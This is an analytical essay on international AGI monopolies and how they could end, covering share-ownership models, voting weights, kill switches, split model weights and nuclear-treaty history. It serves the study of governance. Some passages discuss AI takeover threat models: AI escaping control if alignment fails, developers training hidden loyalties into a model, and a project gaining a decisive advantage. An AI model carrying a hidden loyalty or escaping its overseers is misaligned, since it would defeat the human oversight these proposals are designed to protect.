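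Shares could carry different voting rights. In his example, a Class A share has one vote, Class B has ten and Class C has a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A, but the company might restrict the others to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. No country could own more than some high limit, perhaps 20%. To discourage confiscation, the company could place data centers in several countries and give foreign governments keys to a shared off-switch that works only when two-thirds of them use their keys.

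Bostrom's main reason is that property law is older and better tested than any institution people might invent for AGI. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both countries agreed to stop. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Congress can also override a ratified treaty by passing a later statute, whereas the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including foreigners' property. He accepts that this protection has failed at times, as when Japanese Americans lost property during their wartime internment.

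Bostrom also compares how equally each arrangement would share control, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If the United States nationalized AGI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. An international body could share control more equally than either. Bostrom acknowledges that a project run by the United Nations would be more inclusive, but he doubts that powerful countries would agree to one.

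Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the one-company version, the government could license only the favored firm, restrict its rivals' access to chips and press other countries to ban competing projects, which would create a monopoly with private shareholders. Only the version with several companies needs no monopoly, and Bostrom recognizes that each company would then have less scope to pause. He thinks foreign shareholdings might make other countries race a little less, but he does not think they would make rivals such as China abandon their projects today.

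A reader objected that the plan would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people earned under existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily.

Members could also use Bostrom's model to end a monopoly, by selling the project to several companies with shareholders around the world. Intelsat took a similar route, and its shares traded publicly from 2013 to 2020. But Bostrom means his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and he leaves later arrangements to people who may by then have superintelligent advisers. A plan to sell the monopoly after it had built superintelligence would go beyond what he defends.

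### A simple model of when to open up

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose the only aim is to avoid an irreversible catastrophe, either an AI takeover or a permanent tyranny. Let *m* be the yearly chance of such a catastrophe under the monopoly, *r* the yearly chance under open development, and *c* the one-off risk of the change itself, for example from a rush to build once the ban is lifted. Let *N* be the number of years ahead that matter.

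The chance of getting through *N* years is (1 − *m*)^*N* if the monopoly stays, and (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)^*N* if it ends now. Ending it is therefore better when

1 − *c* > ((1 − *m*) / (1 − *r*))^*N*

The table gives the largest one-off risk worth accepting for different values of *r*, assuming that the monopoly carries a risk of 0.2% a year. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Yearly risk under open development | Looking 20 years ahead | Looking 100 years ahead |
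|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.15% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.2% or more | None | None |

The bottom row supports a permanent monopoly. If open development never becomes safer than the monopoly, ending the monopoly isn't worth any risk over any horizon. The other rows show why people who agree about every risk can disagree about ending it. Suppose open development carries a risk of 0.1% a year and the change carries a one-off risk of 5%. Over 20 years, keeping the monopoly gives a 96.1% chance of avoiding catastrophe and ending it gives 93.1%. Over a century, the figures are 81.9% and 86.0%. Ending the monopoly becomes the better choice at about 51 years, so someone who cares about distant generations has more reason to accept the one-off risk.

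The calculation also gives a rule for timing. Waiting another year adds roughly the difference between *m* and *r* to the total risk, which is 0.1 percentage points in this example, so the members should wait as long as the extra year reduces *c* by more than that. If safety research cut the one-off risk from 5% to 1% over eight years, by half a point a year, and then stopped helping, they should end the monopoly after the eighth year. On this version of the breathing-space argument, the monopoly should end when safety progress slows rather than on a fixed date.

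No one knows the real values. Caplan's 5% is the nearest thing to an estimate. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it is about 0.005% a year, a fortieth of the *m* assumed here. It is a poor substitute for *m* because it includes futures with no world authority, counts only tyrannies that last a thousand years, and leaves out accidents with the monopoly's own AI. But if the true risk under the monopoly were that low, open development would have to be extremely safe to beat it.

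The model treats every catastrophe as equally bad, though people might eventually overthrow a tyranny and could not reverse extinction. It leaves out everything short of catastrophe, such as delayed medicines, higher prices and lost freedom, which mostly count against a monopoly. It also assumes that the yearly risks stay constant, but a monopoly's risk could fall as its rules matured or rise as governments came to depend on it, and over a long horizon even a small drift would change the answer. Members would have choices besides keeping or dropping the ban, such as licensing a second developer and watching what happened.

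Planning an end date could also change the risks while the monopoly lasted. Rivals might stockpile chips for that date, and the dominant member might try to cement its position. The most optimistic assumption is that the members remain free to end the monopoly when the model's estimates favor doing so, but someone who had captured the monopoly would have no reason to let them.

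## Whether a monopoly that builds superintelligence could be ended

Members can end a monopoly only while they can still overrule the body that runs it. If that body built superintelligence, it might become too powerful to overrule, and it could then ignore the end date in its treaty with few consequences. This argument comes from Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note by MacAskill and Hadshar, who think the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. They don't predict that this will happen, but they consider it a serious enough possibility to plan for, and they think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely.

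### From AGI project to world government

The argument assumes that people can solve alignment. An aligned AI still has to follow somebody's aims, so the project must write a constitution or model spec for it. Somebody must also interpret that document where it is unclear and decide when to change it. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. By default, the board would then control how the AGI and every later system the project builds behave.

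This premise seems sound. The founders could give final authority to a court or to their parliaments, but that would only move the power to those bodies. If alignment failed, the AI might escape everyone's control, and the treaty's end date would matter even less.

The next step in the argument is that a large enough intelligence explosion would quickly lead from AGI to superintelligence and give the project a decisive strategic advantage. In 2014, Bostrom defined such an advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or seize the resources of space. The project might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative.

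Whether an end date would end a monopoly depends mostly on whether the monopoly could block rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a leader in AI that uses threats or military action to shut down every other AI program, making its dominance permanent. A monopoly that began as a treaty ban would no longer need the treaty if it could do this. Its members could let the ban expire, and nobody else would still be able to build a rival system.

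A project might not even need force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes an economic route. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leader's relative advantage increases. If each country's output followed the formula 1/(1 − *t*/2), with *t* in years, its first doubling would take a year and each later one half as long as the one before. A leader that started one year early would be twice its rival's size after the leader's first doubling, three times after its second, five times after its third and nine times after its fourth. Real growth would have to slow at some point. Forethought concludes that a leader could produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

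Once the project has such an advantage, it could choose to publish its models or hand the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to do either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Under anarchy, a state that breaks a treaty can expect retaliation from others, which a state at the top of a hierarchy has little reason to fear.

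If the end date falls after the project builds superintelligence, ending the monopoly depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the project. Officials may feel bound by law, and a date in a treaty would help those who wanted to hand power back. If the member governments still ran the board together, they could end the monopoly, because the AI would obey them. They would lose that option if one member or the project's managers took over the AI. The governments might also prefer to keep their power over everyone else, and countries outside the project could not stop them.

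### Where the argument could fail

The argument holds only if AI progress is fast, continues for long enough, and happens mostly inside the project. Forethought accepts that nobody knows whether these conditions will be met. One outcome in the note is "not much", in which bottlenecks hold AI back, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. MacAskill has since put somewhat more weight on a muted "software-only" intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software without a large increase in chips, and this has made him more hesitant about an international project. If progress were slower, the members would still need one another when the treaty came up for renegotiation, and they could largely rely on its end date.

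Economists have a general reason to doubt that any technological lead lasts, which is that rivals invest and imitate. RAND, an American research organization, contrasts two views of an early lead in AGI. On the first, rivals will erode this lead too, and only the speed is uncertain. On the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader entrench itself permanently.

Rivals could also become competitive again by stealing model weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a decisive advantage requires some level of AI that dominates even the level just below it. Current cybersecurity cannot stop a determined state from stealing the weights, so a rival might be only one level behind. A rival that couldn't steal them could sabotage or bomb the data centers, and either might halt development at a site almost at once.

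Stealing AI secrets may get harder as an intelligence explosion proceeds. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no people would know the secrets. They thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

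An international monopoly would face less of this outside pressure than a single country would. Forethought notes that other states could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to get access to a leading country's model weights. A consortium of governments would have more military power and fewer adversaries, and it could include the whole chip supply chain. A treaty ban would also keep rivals' AI further behind. This is a problem for supporters of a transitional monopoly, because the better the monopoly works, the harder it is for outsiders to make it end as promised.

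### A clause that outlives the members' leverage

Forethought still favors an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. This is because MacAskill and Hadshar think that designing an ideal world government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it much better after more thought and with the help of AGI and superintelligence.

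The proposal is to fix each country's voting weight, because countries may one day be able to create digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robots. If votes were allotted by population, the country whose population grew fastest could take over. But fixed weights could quickly end up badly out of proportion to population, which is another reason to review them.

The review could draw on superintelligent advice only once superintelligence exists, but it would have to happen while the weaker members could still enforce the result. In a fast intelligence explosion, there might be no such period.

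Intelsat's interim terms did give way to fairer ones, but the United States might be less willing to accept such a change for AI if its dominance grew over time. In 1964, everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, as Forethought explains, and American negotiators tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible while they had the advantage. The United States also needed other countries throughout, because an international body allocated radio frequencies by one vote per nation and foreign governments had to build or permit the ground stations.

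US allies currently have leverage over AI because two foreign companies, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, play roles in the chip supply chain that nobody else can yet fill. But that leverage could disappear once the United States owned enough chips to build AGI. Allies would therefore be strongest when they signed the interim treaty and weakest when it came up for renegotiation, so they would have to secure anything they wanted from the second negotiation during the first.

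### Votes

The "Intelsat for AGI" plan tries to do this with several safeguards, most of them aimed at the United States. Under the draft, the United States gets 52% of the equity, the other eight founders share 15%, 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Companies may buy equity but get no votes.

A two-thirds requirement for major decisions protects allies against new decisions they dislike, such as a change to the AI's constitution. It does much less to secure an end date, since the United States could veto that too. The draft's list of major decisions also includes enforcing the agreement, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. The list does not include changing the compute threshold, which suggests that the United States could lower the threshold with its own votes alone, widening the monopoly.

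The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States at all. If the rule requires two-thirds of all equity, the United States needs nearly 15 more percentage points, almost everything the other founders hold. But if it counts only voting equity, the American share is larger whenever companies own some of the remaining equity, because their equity carries no votes.

| Who holds the 23% for sale | US share if the reserved 10% carries votes | US share if it does not |
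|---|---|---|
| Countries own all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies own all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

On this count, the United States would have a two-thirds majority by itself before the project had sold any shares. The main proposal keeps it from deciding alone by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's note omits this condition, even though the condition protects the allies more than the vote shares do.

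Forethought uses a simple model to show why several governments are safer than one. If a democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses, and a takeover of the project needs four such leaders to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The calculation assumes the four leaders' chances are independent, but democracies sometimes turn authoritarian at the same time. Where the United States can decide alone, the risk stays at 20%.

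### Kill switches and scattered data centers

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, so if the US government seized the data centers after the project had created AGI, the other countries could shut them down. The threat of a shutdown might be enough to prevent a seizure.

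An off-switch that the nine founding countries could control from their capitals might be hard to build. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone and recommends cutting its data centers off from outside networks. That rules out a remote off-switch, so even the president would have to send the order through a designated person on site. A switch that worked from nine capitals would need either a connection that hackers could attack or trusted staff whom the host government could arrest. If any one founder could shut everything down, an attacker would need to compromise only the founder with the weakest security. Bostrom's shared off-switch for private AI companies, which needs two-thirds of the keys, avoids that problem but would take longer to use.

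MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the kill switches. A milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, would give each founder a share of the chips and the means to destroy only its own. If all the other founders destroyed theirs, half the project's computing power would remain in the United States. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate losing the other half would set the United States back by less than four months. Destroying their chips would hurt the allies more, because they would lose their share of the project.

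### Splitting the model weights

To split the encrypted model weights among the founders, MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the encryption key in a curve. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder gets one other point on the curve. Two points fix a straight line and three fix a parabola, so any six founders can reconstruct a curve of degree five and read off the key. With the right kind of arithmetic, five founders working together learn nothing about the key.

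This checks the United States better than the votes do, because Washington holds only one of the nine points. But six allies could unlock the model without American consent, which might make Washington reluctant to accept the scheme.

Splitting the key protects weights in storage, but the chips must be able to read the weights to run the model. A host government that controlled the building could try to copy them from the running machines. Special hardware can make this harder, and Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible". A government that couldn't copy the weights might still hire or compel the engineers who trained the model to train another on the seized chips. An AI that had already built its successor would pose a similar problem, unless the founders had split the successor's weights too.

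### An AI that serves no single country

The plan's last safeguard is the rule against an AI that is loyal to any one country or person. If the rule worked, the AI would refuse an American president who tried to use it against the allies, no matter who owned the data center. This safeguard could survive a decisive strategic advantage, because the AI would be the source of that advantage.

But an AI that obeyed the project's board would satisfy the rule, and the United States could decide most questions on the board. The AI might carry out a long series of ordinary decisions that all favored the United States without being loyal to it. The allies would also need a way to check that the developers had not trained a hidden loyalty into the model. And if the United States held two-thirds of the votes by itself, it could rewrite the rule.

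*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a mechanism that could help enforce an end date. AI agents would follow their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty, which would give states a way to commit themselves. Under a treaty with a clear expiry date, such an AI would refuse to help anyone enforce the ban after it expired. This would be hard to do with Forethought's draft, which specifies no default if the talks fail, so the AI would have no rule to follow. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove the refusal, so members would have to protect the training process as carefully as the weights.

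### Stopping before the advantage exists

Hastings-Woodhouse relies on checks inside the project, because a project run by one government has no foreign partners to restrain it. The report takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. It recommends a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, that must approve each stage of a model's development by a supermajority. The stages are the start of training, the end of its first phase, any use inside the project, and each new permission for the model. At each stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. If they couldn't, the project would stop.

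That gives the board control earlier than Forethought's plan clearly does. Forethought counts deploying a model as a major decision but doesn't specify whether this includes internal use. An intelligence explosion would come mainly from internal use, with AI systems doing the project's own research. If only public release required a two-thirds vote, the allies might not get to vote until a system was already superintelligent.

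Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, an idea that comes from Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. The staff member would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve longer pauses. For disagreements that take longer to settle, the report recommends a dissent process like the one at the American nuclear regulator, where a three-person panel reviews the complaint. A surrogate could represent the complainant, who would stay anonymous.

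These protections depend on having people in the project who notice problems and object. If the LessWrong commenter is right that AI would eventually do all the sensitive research, leaks would become less likely, but nobody would be left to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend limits on automated research, which the board would have to approve. The report also says the project should prepare for internal power grabs and plan how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away its adversaries' sovereignty. It says this may be impossible, in which case it recommends diplomacy instead.

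Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to start the diplomacy earlier. When AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties on the intelligence explosion. Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement would work. A month is also very short, given that Intelsat's members took four years to replace an existing treaty.

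Members of a monopoly could allow more time for negotiation by forbidding the project to train anything beyond AGI until they had agreed on definitive arrangements, including how exclusivity would end. Every founder would then negotiate while it still had something to withhold. But any government with a veto could stall the project for years, so the project would have to be far enough ahead of its rivals to wait. The United States would give up the most, so it would have the strongest reason to refuse.

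## Sovereignty objections and how duration changes them

A way out of a monopoly matters only if enough governments agree to join. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when the United States proposed it, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, explained why in speeches over the next nine months. He combined several objections that governments could also raise against an AI monopoly. A state would lose the right to make its own decisions about a technology and would have to admit foreign inspectors. The treaty might also freeze the ranking of powers as of the day it was signed, and it might bind states that had never agreed to it. An end date helps much more with some of these objections than with others.

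### Gromyko's case

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko presented an alternative, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would stop making and using atomic weapons and, according to Smith's (1946) summary in an American diplomatic telegram, destroy their existing stocks. Gromyko held that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances", according to The Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946). In July he added that, as a matter of sovereignty, nations would punish violators within their own borders, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*. By the end of that month he was complaining that people had misread this. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports his explanation that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, and that no inspection system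 could guarantee peace.

He gave a fuller account on 14 February, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). He accepted that the inspection body could decide some matters by majority, but not sanctions, because the UN Charter required the five permanent members to agree on them. He argued that if the great powers gave up their veto, the system would rest on the assumption that they were the most likely violators, and this would make them suspicious of one another. That assumption was correct, though, because hardly anyone else could have built a bomb in 1947.

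Gromyko also objected to an international authority that could own and run atomic plants. *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that in March he argued that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, and that countries would end up splitting the profits according to their shares. After the ten-to-none vote for the American plan in December, a Soviet official could easily predict that the Soviet Union would be outvoted on decisions about a plant in the Urals.

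Gromyko's complaint about disarmament was about timing. The American plan put off the ban on bombs indefinitely, until a whole system of control was ready, and eight months had already passed. Meanwhile the United States went on making bombs, which Gromyko described as a lever for political pressure. By March he wanted existing bombs destroyed before anyone signed a treaty. He wanted a date for the United States to give up its bombs, but he did not ask when the Authority would close.

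### The American answer

Warren Austin, the American representative, replied at the same meeting. He welcomed Gromyko's statement that violators must not go unpunished, and argued that this left mainly the legal question of whether states could set up effective enforcement within the UN Charter without relying only on the Security Council.

Austin addressed the ban on national bombs by reading from the findings of the Atomic Energy Commission, which agreed with the American consultants that one system had to cover peaceful and military work. The Commission found that a treaty outlawing such bombs, "if standing alone, would fail" to protect the states that complied with it. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, had made the same point the previous July by listing older bans that states had broken, including those on poisoning wells and on certain explosive projectiles.

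Later Soviet conduct supported Austin. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which did not provide for inspections, and then ran an enormous secret weapons program in breach of it. But his reply did not address the complaint about timing. The United States could have kept its demand for inspection and still named a date or a stage of the plan at which it would stop making bombs.

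### Giving up a choice about AI

A state that gave up uranium enrichment lost a route to bombs and some control over its electricity supply. Frontier AI may also affect schools, hospitals, courts and the army, so a state that gave up developing it would lose self-determination in more areas. Most countries can't train a frontier model today, so they would be giving up an option rather than an industry. The United States, China and a few countries that might hope to join them would lose the most.

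Refusing an international monopoly doesn't preserve a country's self-determination if someone else then builds superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A small state may have to choose between an international body in which it has a minor vote and a foreign project in which it has none.

A compute threshold that falls over time would bring ordinary AI under the monopoly's control, though a ten-year term would limit how far this can go. After thirty years without training frontier models, a country would have few engineers who knew how, so it might not be able to use a restored right to build for years.

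### Inspectors

Intrusive inspection is a weaker objection to a monopoly specifically, because licensing or a complete ban would also need inspectors. The American consultants of 1946 even thought a monopoly would need fewer inspectors, since any mine outside it would be a violation.

What inspectors learn may matter more than their number. An inspector who checks that a data center is not training a forbidden model could also learn military secrets or a company's methods. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect sites instead, reading the code and reporting only whether the facility complies. They call this speculative. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, and a government that feared hidden loyalties in the monopoly's models would fear them in the inspector too.

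An end date would stop inspections, but inspectors would still know what they had seen. A promise to limit inspections to ten years would therefore do little for a state with secrets to protect. It would do more for a state that mainly resents the intrusion, especially since inspectors would probably have to enter smaller and more private sites as the years passed.

### The ranking on the day of signing

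Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the American plan aimed at a monopoly for one country. He called this an illusion because no country could keep such a monopoly indefinitely, and he thought everyone agreed on that. Waiting therefore looked better to Moscow than signing, since the American lead would disappear once Soviet scientists caught up, and a treaty would have stopped them from catching up.

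A rising power in AI would reason the same way, so duration affects this objection more than any other. A country that expects to draw level in five years loses far more from a permanent freeze than from a short one. But even under a short freeze, the leading member may be further ahead when the treaty ends than when it began if it runs the joint laboratory, employs most of its staff and hosts its machines. A term limit helps a challenger only if the treaty also shares out the knowledge and the hardware during the term.

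### States that never agreed

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A monopoly that left such states free to build frontier AI would fail, so its supporters need some way to restrict them.

The UN Security Council has a legal way to impose a monopoly on states that object, since it can bind every UN member when it finds a threat to peace. Its Resolution 1540 in 2004 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, whether or not they had signed the relevant treaties. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution. The Council could therefore force a monopoly on Brazil or Nigeria, but not on the United States or China, which matter most.

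The other ways are economic pressure, as in the threat Forethought proposes to end all AI-related trade, and force, which MIRI's draft agreement would allow even against states that had not signed. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. A government that joined because others had threatened to bomb its data centers could later argue that it had never been bound. An end date has some value because it shortens the time a state is subject to rules it rejected, but it does not create consent, since the state had no more say in the date than in the other terms.

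### What the law assumes when a treaty gives no end

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no end date and no exit clause may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. That right would be hard to infer from a treaty creating a monopoly whose whole purpose is to keep anyone else from building frontier AI.

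Past treaties show that the exit clause often matters more than the stated term.

| Treaty | Stated term | Exit clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, 1966 | None | None | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1997; the UN replied that every other party would have to agree |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months' notice | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
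| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice | The United States left in 2002 |
| Hungarian-Czechoslovak treaty on Danube dams, 1977 | None | None | In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary could not end it alone |

The Danube case comes closest to an AI monopoly, because the two countries had agreed to build and run a project together. Hungary argued, among other things, that environmental knowledge had advanced since 1977. The court answered that such advances were not completely unforeseen, and that a change of circumstances can end a treaty only in exceptional cases. A member that wanted to leave an AI monopoly because alignment research had succeeded would probably get the same answer, since everyone would have expected research to advance.

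If the members of an international monopoly signed a treaty that, like the MAGIC proposal, had no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would keep them from withdrawing. It would probably do the same under Forethought's draft, at least until the deadline for new terms. Miotti's treaty and MIRI's agreement have their own withdrawal clauses, which would apply instead.

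No wording can make a treaty permanent in law, because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties end any treaty at any time if they all consent. In a treaty with 30 or 190 members, however, one government that likes the arrangement can prevent that. The United States is also powerful enough that nobody could make it stay in a monopoly by citing Article 56. It has signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

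### Twenty-five years that became indefinite

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best test of whether a temporary inequality stays temporary. It recognizes the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Only these five had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, the treaty's cutoff. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got help with civilian nuclear technology and, in Article VI, a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline.

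The American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 had no time limit. Italy and West Germany, which could have built bombs, objected to binding themselves forever, and the final text gave the treaty a first term of 25 years. After that, a majority of the members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not let it lapse immediately. Any member could also leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

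The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the conference to decide on its extension met in New York in 1995. Some non-aligned countries, led by Indonesia, wanted a series of 25-year periods, which would have given them a recurring chance to press the nuclear states on disarmament. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the members adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles that called for a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has not come into force.

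Much of what the critics had predicted came true. The five nuclear states kept their weapons and their status, and the other members could no longer threaten not to renew the treaty. India, which never joined, had long attacked the treaty as discriminatory, and Jaswant Singh, a government adviser, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. In July 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, after talks that the nuclear states boycotted.

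Many non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted it to last because it also kept their neighbors from getting the bomb. Members of an AI monopoly might likewise vote to renew it, even if they thought it unfair, because the alternative would be a neighbor with its own superhuman AI. A renewal vote is thus poor evidence that members are content with the terms.

### Whether a promised end helps governments sign

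The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term helped bring in Italy and West Germany, which both ratified in 1975, and the prospect of renegotiation also eased entry into Intelsat. But the 25-year term only postponed the argument over inequality. By 1995, the members that disliked the bargain had gone a quarter of a century without nuclear weapons, and most could no longer credibly threaten to build them.

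The value of a promised end date depends on how likely it is to be honored. Suppose a government looks 50 years ahead and is offered a monopoly that should end after ten, but would last all 50 if the others broke the promise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will honor the date, it expects 14 years of exclusion. At 50% it expects 30 years, and at 10% it expects 46, which is hardly better than a permanent monopoly. Governments with little trust in the leading member, which are also the most likely to stay out, would therefore concede little in exchange for the promise.

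The end date would be more credible if the monopoly expired automatically unless members voted to renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had no automatic expiry. Negotiators could also set deadlines for the strongest members' obligations, such as handing over a share of the machines by the third year. Gromyko asked for this kind of deadline, and the non-nuclear states never got one for disarmament.

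An end date may also not fully restore national control. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed six countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority, had a 50-year term and expired in July 2002. The industries then passed to the European Community's ordinary rules. Few people minded by then, because the members had spent decades building institutions they trusted more than the old arrangement.

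### Rivals with the means to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues raise a security objection that doesn't depend on law or consent. They argue that if one state tried to monopolize superintelligence, its rivals would wreck the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting model weights or making chips fail more often, then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missile strikes.

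A state would struggle to protect its project. Data centers above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Underground sites would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could strike during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue mainly against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They mention an international consortium along the lines of the Baruch Plan in one sentence, and dismiss it because policymakers have shown less interest in it. Policymakers' lack of interest in 2025 does not show that rivals would sabotage a consortium. If the United States and China were both members with real access, neither would have much reason to bomb the shared laboratory. A consortium of only the United States and its allies would face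 nearly the same threat as an American project, because the two would look alike to China.

A promise to end the monopoly after ten years would do little to reassure an excluded rival. The rival would fear that the project might achieve so much in its first year or two that ending the monopoly later would not matter.

Members could also enforce an end date more easily if the monopoly's data centers stayed vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden their data centers, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. But the United States left that treaty after thirty years, and Hendrycks and colleagues list a missile shield among the things superintelligence might produce, so the project could become safe from attack once it succeeded. They also write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", so it is a poor basis for a permanent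 monopoly.

### An off-switch in every member's hands

The multi-sovereign deterrence proposal, which would put computing resources under an international organization, tries to make that threat part of the institution. The organization would punish violations by cutting off access to its models and machines. A minority of member states could also use the shared off-switches. The illustrative threshold is about 30%, though it could be higher, and at 30% six of 20 equal members could stop the project. The organization would keep its machines at a few sites far from cities, so that few people would die if a state acting alone attacked one as a last resort.

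A switch that lets 30% of members stop the project does more for the sovereignty of small members than votes on a board would. If it worked, six small countries could check a superpower. The switch also addresses part of Gromyko's complaint about majorities, since a minority bloc could protect itself without each great power having a veto.

The last resort is much less equally available, because few countries have missiles that could reach a guarded site on another continent. A minority could also use the switch to bargain, shutting the machines down until it got a larger share of the benefits. Switching the project off would not give anyone the right to build AI independently, so if 30% of the members kept it off, the world would have a prohibition that most members had never voted for.

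The plan treats exclusivity as open-ended, and its scope would widen as better algorithms lowered the compute threshold. Once the situation had stabilized, states would get back more computing power to run the organization's models for approved purposes, but development would stay with the organization. The organization's voting rules would initially be modeled on those of the Coal and Steel Community, but the plan does not copy that community's 50-year term.

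Its treatment of outsiders is harsher. Willing states would announce in advance the thresholds at which they would intervene, to push reluctant governments to join. According to the proposal, resisting cooperation is dangerous in any case, because a nuclear power that feared another's AI might escalate before it was too late. That may be true, but a country that joined to avoid that danger would have given only weak consent, and it could be the first to leave when the threat weakened.

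### Positions in late 2026

No major government has come close to accepting any of this. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, backed a US-led body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. The body would set standards, and nobody would give up the right to build. Even so, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, expected limited results because the two countries still had to protect themselves against each other.

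In September 2026 Trump refused a joint AI venture with China. After a summit late that month, the two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. VOA reported in October that Trump did not want to share the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be about the most the relationship could support. He noted that China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, and a country in that position has the most to lose from a freeze.

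On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China did not sign. Asked about it the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" (VOA, 2026). Beijing would see Forethought's nine founding countries as another such grouping.

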